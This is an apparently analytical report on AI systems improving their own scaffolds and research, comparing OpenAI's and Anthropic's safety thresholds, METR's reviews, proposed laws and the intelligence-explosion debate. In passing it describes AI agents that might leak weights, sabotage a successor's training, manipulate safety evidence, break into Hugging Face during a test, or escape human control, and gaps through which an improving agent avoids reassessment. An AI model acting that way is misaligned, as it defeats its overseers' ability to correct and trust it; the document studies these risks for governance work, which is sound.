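A scaffold evolved with one model often works to some extent with others. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 and then moved unchanged to three other models and two other settings of the same model. All five scores rose, by between 2.3 and 10.1 points. The benchmark had 89 tasks, so the smallest gain amounts to about two tasks. In *HarnessNet* (2026), a scaffold evolved with a small Qwen model also worked with a Gemma model from a different family, raising its success rate on simulated household tasks from under half to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues moved their scaffold to the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then scored 96.9% on Polyglot,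 though some of that score reflects what the larger model could already do.

A copied scaffold may still perform poorly on new tasks. Xia and colleagues tested a rival method, Meta-Harness, which gained 2.0 points on the tasks used for evolution but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. *HarnessCompass* (2026) also reports that edits made without safeguards can overfit to the tasks that guided them. *CoTrace* reports that much of a gain can depend on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. A person who copies a scaffold therefore gets an easy starting point, but may have to adapt it before it helps much.

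### What a copied scaffold cannot supply

A scaffold lets people get more out of existing models, but someone still has to train the next one. Bodkin and colleagues argue that consequential recursive self-improvement needs frontier models, large datasets and a lot of computing power. They therefore consider automated research at the leading laboratories a much larger and more immediate threat than self-improving systems that people build with open-weight or public models.

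This concentration also helps with containment. A secret project to train a frontier model would need so much computing power that the company's own managers should notice it, while a scaffold loop that costs $8 would be too small an expense to attract attention.

Although weights are expensive to make, they are easy to copy, so the protection lasts only while they stay secret. Cao's worst case is a leak, possibly by an AI agent, after which anyone with suitable hardware could run the model. Developers also release strong models on purpose, and each release improves what every existing scaffold can do. People who download a model can also change its weights, as SIA did with gpt-oss-120b.

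On balance, the 2024 argument is right that scaffold advances are easy to copy and hard to withdraw. This matters most for abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level, such as breaking into computers, because a widely copied scaffold could bring many released models up to that level. The argument is less convincing about uncontrolled self-improvement, because people who can't train strong models have to wait for others to release them.

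Development software falls between scaffolds and weights. People can copy it as easily as a scaffold, but a faster program for training frontier models is of little use to someone without the chips to run it:

| | Scaffold | Development software | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the change? | Yes, and one loop produces little to read | Yes, but it can arrive faster than people can review it | No, people have to test the model |
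| Can people undo it? | Usually one edit at a time | They can restore the program, but not the models it has already shaped | They can go back to an old model or retrain |
| What does it cost to make? | As little as a few dollars | From days of automated tests to many training runs | Modest for small added weights, enormous for a frontier model |
| How easily can others copy it? | Very easily once published, though it may need adapting | Easily once published, but it mainly helps people who train models | Easily after a release or leak, otherwise they must train their own |

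## What company rules and laws count as self-improvement

People can read and undo a scaffold edit only if they have a reason to look at it. The leading AI developers publish safety policies that set out when they will look and how they will respond to what they find. These policies define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A threshold for self-improvement can apply to a model, to the agent built around it, or to the pace of the company's research. When an agent writes itself better tools, the agent changes but the model doesn't, and research may or may not speed up. Whether the company has to respond can therefore depend on which of these its threshold measures.

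### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines the last as an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. It sets two levels:

- **High:** the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had been given an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant in 2024.
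- **Critical:** the model can carry out AI research with no people involved.

OpenAI would consider a model Critical if either of two signs appeared. The early sign is an agent that does a research scientist's work better than people do. The late sign is a jump between model generations, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

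These definitions mix all three kinds of threshold. The High threshold concerns a model's effect on people's work, the early sign of Critical concerns an agent, and the late sign concerns the pace of research. A better scaffold could help a company reach any of them, because none requires a change to the weights.

To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance which scores count as warning signs. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and any other evidence, and can ask for deeper studies, including tests by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

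At the High level, the only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for self-improvement is stronger security. Its list for cybersecurity at the same level is longer and includes protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. The difference is odd, because a model that assists every researcher is already in large-scale internal use. OpenAI partly fills the gap elsewhere in the framework. If a model at the High level can also carry out long tasks without direction, one listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

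OpenAI describes High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as a deadline for major progress on safety and security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that the median researcher who uses coding agents runs up more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay. These figures bear on whether OpenAI is close to High, but they only measure how much the agents run. An agent could spend a workday on something a mid-career engineer would finish in an hour, so the figures can't show whether the agents help as much as that engineer would.

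#### What a Critical rating has meant so far

OpenAI's rule at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI released a second model with that rating to a small group of vetted customers. So a model rated Critical can still be released, and OpenAI itself judges when its safeguards are sufficient.

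In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it rated Astra Critical (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The September announcement linked to the April 2025 update, and OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels in November. The rewrite could change the self-improvement thresholds.

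### Anthropic's measure of pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers quickly. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed in either of two cases:

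- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so doubling would require roughly that gain in one year.

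This threshold is much harder to reach than doubling what researchers get done, because of bottlenecks such as scarce chips. Anthropic (2026) clarified the point in April after readers noticed that the earlier wording could mean either.

Anthropic narrowed the definition again in July. Suppose discoveries have become so hard that progress without AI would have fallen to half its former rate, and AI keeps it at the old rate. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but Anthropic would not count this. The table shows how the rule works, with 1.0 as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much:

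| What happened | Rate without AI's help | Actual rate | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research got harder and AI made up for it | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| AI sped up otherwise steady research | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes, if further acceleration looks likely |
| The company doubled its pace with more staff and chips | 2.0 | 2.0 | No |

Anthropic reasons that in the first case the trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That makes sense for detecting an acceleration, but a company in the first row would depend on AI for half its progress, and people there might already be struggling to supervise the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define.

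#### What Anthropic promises to do

Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI-development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles. It also plans to pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports with at least one outside reviewer.

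Anthropic sets a higher standard for the whole industry. A developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that its models do not have dangerous goals, and that even a malicious employee with full access couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. It should also allow for the possibility that its AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

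Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise it may pause but doesn't promise to. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, but OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards, under several conditions, if another developer releases an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards.

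A separate Anthropic threshold may matter more for coding agents. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a system might interfere with its successor's training or with evidence about its own safety. A new tool can immediately give an agent more access, so a scaffold change could bring a system under this threshold even if the pace of research stays the same.

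| Threshold | What it concerns | What crosses it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model's effect on researchers | Help equal to a strong engineer for each researcher | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An agent or the pace of research | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | A halt until safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models or the pace of research | Ability to replace its researchers, or doubled progress due largely to AI | Extensive logging, testing and outside review |
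| Anthropic, high-stakes use | A system and its access | A plausible ability to carry out serious sabotage | A public account of the risk and the monitoring |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pace thresholds are far apart. A company with the doubling in pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026 would be near Anthropic's threshold but less than halfway to OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the companies use different starting periods and OpenAI measures the time between model generations.

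### How good the evidence has been

How useful a threshold is depends on the evidence a company collects about it. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That month Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

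METR reviewed a judgement of this kind in May 2026. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a sample this small, one such mistake could noticeably change the result.

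METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration before full automation. This is the omission that would most easily let the effects of better tools go undetected. If a new scaffold let each researcher run twice as many useful experiments, but people still chose every one, an assessment that tested only for full automation would miss the speedup, even if the next model arrived months early.

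METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a key field of research. Part of that evidence was that nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many outsiders can use, but it would be weak evidence about an agent that only the company's own staff had seen.

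METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would show a change earlier. It published a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to its report. METR still advises people to read the first review, which assessed Anthropic's original report.

### When a company tests again

How thoroughly a company tests a model is separate from how soon it retests the model. OpenAI tests with the strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do later, since scaffolds keep improving. According to its April 2026 policy, as quoted in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Google DeepMind also tests with suitable scaffolds and extra computing power to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model.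 Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify a scaffold.

Testing an agent with a good scaffold still can't show what it could do with tools it invents six months later. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that the policies fall short here because companies mostly reassess a model after training events. An agent could rewrite its scaffold between two such events, and nothing would prompt a new test, even if the changes took the agent past a threshold.

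Their evidence holds for one company but is out of date for another. They quote Google DeepMind's policy as tying assessment to the end of a post-training run, the later stage of training that turns a model into a useful assistant. That is a training event, so a company that does no further training on a model will never have one.

For Anthropic, they cite a rule that called for reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. They attribute this rule to the 2026 policy, but the words appear there only in the history of changes, in an entry describing the October 2024 version. Another quotation they use, about how hard it is to set a safety margin between tests, comes from the same entry.

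Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has trained a new model. If it decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Even with a fixed reporting schedule, the public may learn about a change months after it happens. A report published on 31 January may cover the company's models only up to 1 January, and the next may not appear until 31 July. If an agent gained a powerful tool on 2 January, the public might first read about it almost seven months later.

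OpenAI's rules also reach beyond training. They apply to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. OpenAI's examples include:

- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including important agents that only its own staff use
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as major new features, that makes the earlier assessment out of date

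Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that the first clause partly answers their objection. But they point out that OpenAI decides when to apply it, and that it requires a large advance at the frontier. An agent could keep expanding its own abilities for some time before anyone at the company decided it had advanced enough for the clause to apply.

So their general claim is too strong for the current policies, but a narrower version holds. All these rules depend on somebody noticing that the agent has improved. The policies do not require a company to record each scaffold change and test the combined effect of the changes. The researchers find a similar gap in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing AI systems. Inspect can record which tools an agent starts with, but its basic record of a test doesn't show whether the agent gave itself new abilities during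 the test.

OpenAI has since added another kind of check, a safety review that a model needs before it moves to its next stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off systems, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. An internal agent that gains new tools doesn't change stage, so it may not need another review. But OpenAI also says it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, which gives it a better chance of noticing what the agent can now do.

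### A frozen model with a much better agent

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the wording of these rules. Suppose a company tests a model in January with its best scaffold, finds that no threshold has been crossed, and releases the model. It also uses the model in an internal coding agent, which can complete 20% of a fixed set of research tasks without help. Over the next four months, the agent writes 40 tools for jobs such as launching experiments and reading their logs. Each tool raises the agent's completion rate by about one percentage point, so by May it completes 60% of the tasks, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

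| Rule, if the company had adopted it | Would it prompt a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's training trigger | No, because there has been no training |
| OpenAI's clause on agents | Yes, if the agent substantially advances the frontier and could plausibly reach a threshold |
| OpenAI's clause on changed deployment | Probably, if the new tools make the January assessment out of date |
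| Anthropic's regular report | Yes, at the next scheduled report |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the 30-day rule applies here, because Anthropic wrote it about models. The rule compares an internal model with all the models whose risks the company has already analysed, and this model is one of them. The rule therefore doesn't literally apply, because a model can't pose greater risks than itself. Given the rule's purpose, though, it should apply, since the January analysis no longer describes what the system can do. Anthropic could remove the doubt by rewriting the rule to compare systems instead of models.

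The policy contains one test that depends on how a model is used. Anthropic's reports must cover any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If new tools allowed the company to hand whole research projects to thousands of copies of the agent, the deployment would meet that description even if the model's weights had not changed. It would not meet the description if a person still had to approve each experiment.

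OpenAI's clauses are weak in a different way because they don't require the company to compare the May agent with the January one. No single tool in this example is a big change, so the tripled success rate shows up only if the company makes that comparison, as SAHOO did by comparing each revision with the starting point. A company that wanted the clauses to work would have to keep the January agent for reference.

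A new assessment also doesn't mean the agent has crossed a threshold. Suppose the company's research is 1.3 times as fast as before. That is well short of both Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. The agent might have reached OpenAI's High level, if it now helps each researcher as much as a good engineer would have in 2024. In that case the main new requirement would be stronger security, which would not slow the rewriting of tools.

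The gap closes when a company trains its next model, because each of the three companies would assess its own new model. The gap may therefore last only a few months, but during that time the improved agent is helping to write the training code and data for the next model.

### What the law adds

Legal duties could matter where company policies leave room for judgement, because a company can rewrite its own policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law now requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, because the law may define terms such as "catastrophic risk" differently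 from Anthropic's own policy.

A company's account of how it complies can't establish whether SB 53, the EU code or New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, applies to internal use, automated research or scaffold changes. As the worked case shows, that would depend on the wording that triggers each duty. A duty that begins when a company releases a model would not cover an agent that only its staff use. A duty to update an assessment after further training would not cover the 40 new tools, but a duty to update it whenever the risk changes materially could.

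OpenAI has asked for rules aimed more directly at self-improvement. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to disclose their progress towards self-improvement. In September it also proposed international technical standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). These would include common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, procedures for reporting incidents, and rules on human oversight that could trigger an immediate review.

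A trigger based on oversight could cover the agent in the worked case. If people could no longer follow how its tools worked or why it had chosen its experiments, that would be grounds for a review, whether or not the company had trained anything. How well the trigger worked would depend largely on who had to notice the loss of oversight and what the company had to do next.

The proposal leaves governments to decide whether and how to put the standards into law. OpenAI says it does not intend them as a system of licences, compulsory testing before release or official approval of models. But Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks its framework and Anthropic's policy may eventually need to become widely mandated standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.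 If lawmakers copied the current texts, they would also copy the difference between a doubling and a fivefold speed-up, and the uncertainty about how to treat a model that stays the same while its agent improves.

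## When researchers think the loops become dangerous

Lawmakers who want a rule on self-improvement have to choose what triggers it, and researchers disagree about which event matters. Some are already worried, because an agent with good tools can do serious harm with its current model. Others would worry much more once people stopped directing AI research, or once AI progress accelerated without extra people or chips.

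### Dangerous agents without an intelligence explosion

The writer who separated scaffold improvement from faster research in an online post thinks that much of the immediate danger comes from scaffolds. Better planning and tools can let an agent do economically or politically important work with hardly anyone watching. It doesn't need to escape, because people willingly give it access to their systems. The writer also thinks this kind of improvement takes few resources and is hard to predict, so dangerous agents could arrive earlier than people expect.

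Recent events support part of this argument, that AI can be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that they would expect major changes even if models never improved again. Their example is Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks, faster than people could fix them. An attacker with the same agent could have looked for the same flaws. OpenAI's agents also broke into parts of Hugging Face during a test.

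But neither case shows that better scaffolds were responsible. Mythos Preview was a new model, and the Hugging Face breach is evidence of what agents can do, but not of how much they gain by rewriting their tools. When researchers put one model into several well-built scaffolds, it usually performed about the same in each. A company that tests a model with a good scaffold should therefore see most of the danger before release. Better scaffolds are more worrying for models that anyone can download.

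A reader of the post gave a reason to doubt that scaffold improvement would run away. The reader argued that self-improvement becomes explosive only if a system gains ability faster than complexity, and an agent that keeps adding patches and workarounds may not do that. Ten tools form 45 pairs in which one tool could interfere with the other, and 40 tools form 780. The final version of AIDE² already contained changes whose effect its developers couldn't identify. Still, an agent could become dangerous well before complexity stopped it from improving.

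### When people stop directing the research

Favaro and Clark put the greatest uncertainty later, at the point where AI systems design and develop their own successors. They divide the work of building a model into engineering and research. In engineering, people now supply the goal and Claude can often work out the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is much worse at choosing which experiments are worth running. They describe three possible futures:

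| Scenario | What people do | What limits progress | How likely Anthropic thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Supply the research judgement that AI lacks | Missing ideas, or shortages of chips and power | Unlikely |
| Gains compound | Choose research directions and judge results | The work people still do, such as code review | Probably where AI is heading |
| AI builds its successors | Oversee and check the work | Mainly computing power | Plausible, but not inevitable |

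The middle scenario has its own dangers. For example, a government could use the extra productivity for surveillance or for propaganda tailored to each citizen. But people would still decide what to build and whether to trust the results.

In the last scenario, rare faults could become more common as each model builds the next. If a model misbehaved in one task out of 1,000 and the rate doubled with each generation, after seven generations it would be 128 out of 1,000. Anthropic gives no such rate. It also considers the opposite outcome, in which well-behaved models solve safety problems that people could not, or choose to stop. It admits that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell which of these was happening.

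#### How close AI is to choosing the direction

In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

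The agents designed every experiment themselves, which makes this a better test of research ability than rewriting a program to run faster. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The other experiment tested judgement more directly. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It picked the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

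Those figures make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If research decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, the April model would have the better idea about 42% of the time. Its suggestions would be useful, but a company that let them override its researchers' choices would often be worse off.

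In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said METR had concluded that, as of November, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

#### A change that may have no date

Waiting for people to stop directing research is difficult because they may never stop on a particular day. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a Chinese proposal, not yet peer-reviewed, that ranks AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by how much of their own improvement they control. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, notes that the proposal describes a gradual handover. There may therefore be no obvious last model built by humans.

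People could also keep the formal right to decide while losing the ability to decide well. A researcher who approves three experiments a day can think about each one. If agents propose 300, an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each. According to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), Dawn Song of Meta told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor AI agents' work because human ability alone is too limited.

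A better scaffold can cause the same loss of control even when the model stays the same. If the scaffold makes an agent better at launching experiments and summarising their results, the supervisor may end up reading only the summaries.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement. Field reports that researchers at the leading companies worry about automating their own job more than any other. By his definition, however, a company that completely automated its research would not have achieved recursive self-improvement if the AI's successors were no better at research.

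#### The option to slow down

Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A single company could pause immediately, but they think this would mainly change which company led. A more useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The laboratories would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

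Verifying a pause is hard because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. A scaffold loop as cheap to run as ELITE's would be even harder to detect. An agreement that covered only training would let every company keep improving its agents during the pause, and perhaps prepare better training code for when it ended.

Critics have attacked the proposal and Anthropic's motives. Outlook Business reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thinks Anthropic doesn't really want a pause and hoped to benefit from the discussion before its stock-market listing. David Sacks, a former adviser to Donald Trump, mocked the company for warning of disaster while racing ahead. Even if the critics are right about Anthropic's motives, they haven't shown that its account of the risk is wrong.

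*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a more substantial objection. It calls for regulating dangerous uses of AI while improving the underlying technology as quickly as possible. That approach would make sense if the only danger came from how people use finished products, but it would not help with a fault that arose inside a company while one model was building the next.

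Support for slowing down grew during the autumn. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a later call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

### When progress speeds itself up

Other researchers are most concerned about speed. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, has 22 authors. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter are named first, and the others include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company researchers signed in a personal capacity.

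Some researchers define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less, a looser definition than the infinite growth some economists have in mind. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system, fully automating this research could add the equivalent of millions more. The copies would help build better successors, so the effective workforce would keep growing.

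Chan and his co-authors see three dangers in such an acceleration:

- New abilities, such as help with making a pandemic virus, could arrive before society had prepared for them.
- People might have little or no oversight of the research, and superintelligent systems could permanently escape their control.
- A company or country with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one, and even the prospect of this could start an international conflict.

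Speed makes safety testing harder too. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that with each new model, there is less time to check its safety before it helps build the next. A two-month test is useful if models arrive every six months, but if they arrive every month, two more will have appeared before the test is finished.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. The dates can't show how much each model contributed to the next, but they leave little time for a slow evaluation between runs.

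#### Why the length of each cycle matters

The group accepts that an intelligence explosion may not happen. According to InfoCom, the obstacles they name include limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a mathematical objection to the most extreme forecasts. It finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also highlights the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes.

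Suppose the first new model doubles research ability, the next multiplies it by 4, then 8, then 16 and so on, and each takes six months to build. Ability rises 8-fold in one year, about 1,000-fold in two and about 2 million-fold in three. This is much faster than ordinary exponential growth, but ability stays finite because only two generations fit into each year. It could become infinite by a certain date only if the time needed to build each generation kept shrinking toward zero.

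Growth in the example is finite but still dangerous, since a 1,000-fold rise in two years would be enough to overwhelm any government. The two loops also differ in speed. ELITE completed ten rounds of scaffold changes in under five hours, while a new frontier model takes far longer to develop. But scaffold gains tend to shrink, so a shorter cycle may just exhaust them sooner. If a company runs both loops, each new model could make further scaffold improvements possible.

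#### Whether it has started

In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which persuaded some researchers that the acceleration had begun. Because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is partly redacted, outsiders have had to reason from that headline figure.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress must conceal a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Overall progress also depends on training compute, which had not sped up, so she estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments grows as it did before, then

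speed-up of labour = (speed-up of algorithms)²

That gives a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises it to perhaps 10, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. If such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Cotra emphasises that the figure of 10 is very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's unreliable staff polls, but it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see its unredacted version.

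Anthropic's position has moved closer to hers. In its filing for a stock-market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

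GovAI's joint paper proposes placing auditors inside the companies to find out whether progress is speeding up. Companies would also have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast progress is, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. These measures would work well for tools, because a scaffold that sped up research would change what a company reported even if it had not trained a new model. The paper also suggests limiting how fast capabilities can advance and having the option to shut down dangerous experiments.

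### What the sceptics think is missing

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He points out that computer systems have improved themselves for decades, through methods such as evolutionary computation, without setting off runaway improvement. He thinks that to improve recursively, a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

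The same article also describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that automates training experiments. The system spent four rounds trying to improve a model with 30 billion weights, using the results of each round to change its approach to the next, but the model's benchmark score rose only modestly.

Bentley's objection is strong against the idea of an AI that doesn't need people. AI systems already help with training code and chip design, but real-world testing takes time however clever the researcher is. A new battery, for example, still has to go through its charging cycles. The objection is weaker against the other concerns. An agent that depends on people for its chips can still do serious damage, and a company can lose the ability to follow its own research long before its AI can build a factory.

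Any improvement loop needs a signal that shows whether a change was an improvement. Salvaggio (2026) asks where that signal comes from. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, particularly in mathematics and code. This helps explain why models have become much better at those problems, but it doesn't imply that they have become better at the parts of research that have no such check.

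Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can make up for the missing judgement. Because the copies share the same training, they tend to choose similar tasks and repeat each other's mistakes. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the echoes turn into noise. His evidence is the study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents responded poorly to feedback and did not start again when an approach had clearly failed.

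Anthropic in effect replies that research depends less on such judgement than people think. Favaro and Clark argue that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work, and progress would still speed up.

The disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research a program can check. If a program can check most of it, a loop could make a lot of progress before it needed better judgement. If long-run progress depends on the part a program can't check, the current acceleration should fade as companies run out of well-specified problems. METR's doubling can't settle this, because it applies to well-specified tasks.

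Salvaggio's argument applies equally to tools and models. There is a clear test for a faster kernel or a model that solves more equations, but not for a debugging tool that makes code easier to understand or a model with better research taste. By his reasoning, whether anyone can measure an improvement matters more than whether it is in the scaffold or the weights.

*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes two other doubters. Arun Rao of UCLA expects slower progress than Anthropic does, and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School saw some marketing in Anthropic's essay, but also very sincere beliefs.

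### Researchers who see one loop

Some researchers treat improvements to tools and models as parts of the same loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a "software feedback loop" in which AI improves algorithms, training data and "post-training enhancements", which are techniques, such as better scaffolds, that get more out of a finished model. In this account, what matters is the total rate of improvement, whether it comes from the weights or the software around them.

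Counting gains from tools and models together is a sensible way to forecast progress. If a new scaffold and a new model each make research 20% faster, the combined gain is 44%. Counting them together is less useful for deciding how to respond, because a faulty tool is usually easier to undo than a faulty model.

New evidence may not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that when researchers use AI tools in their own work, some observers see the start of a feedback loop and others see something mundane. The two sides make different assumptions about how research works, so each can fit the same new data into its own account. CSET concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and that governments should prepare now. After METR's report, Rachel Steratore of the research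 organisation RAND also told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare.

### What the forecasts predict

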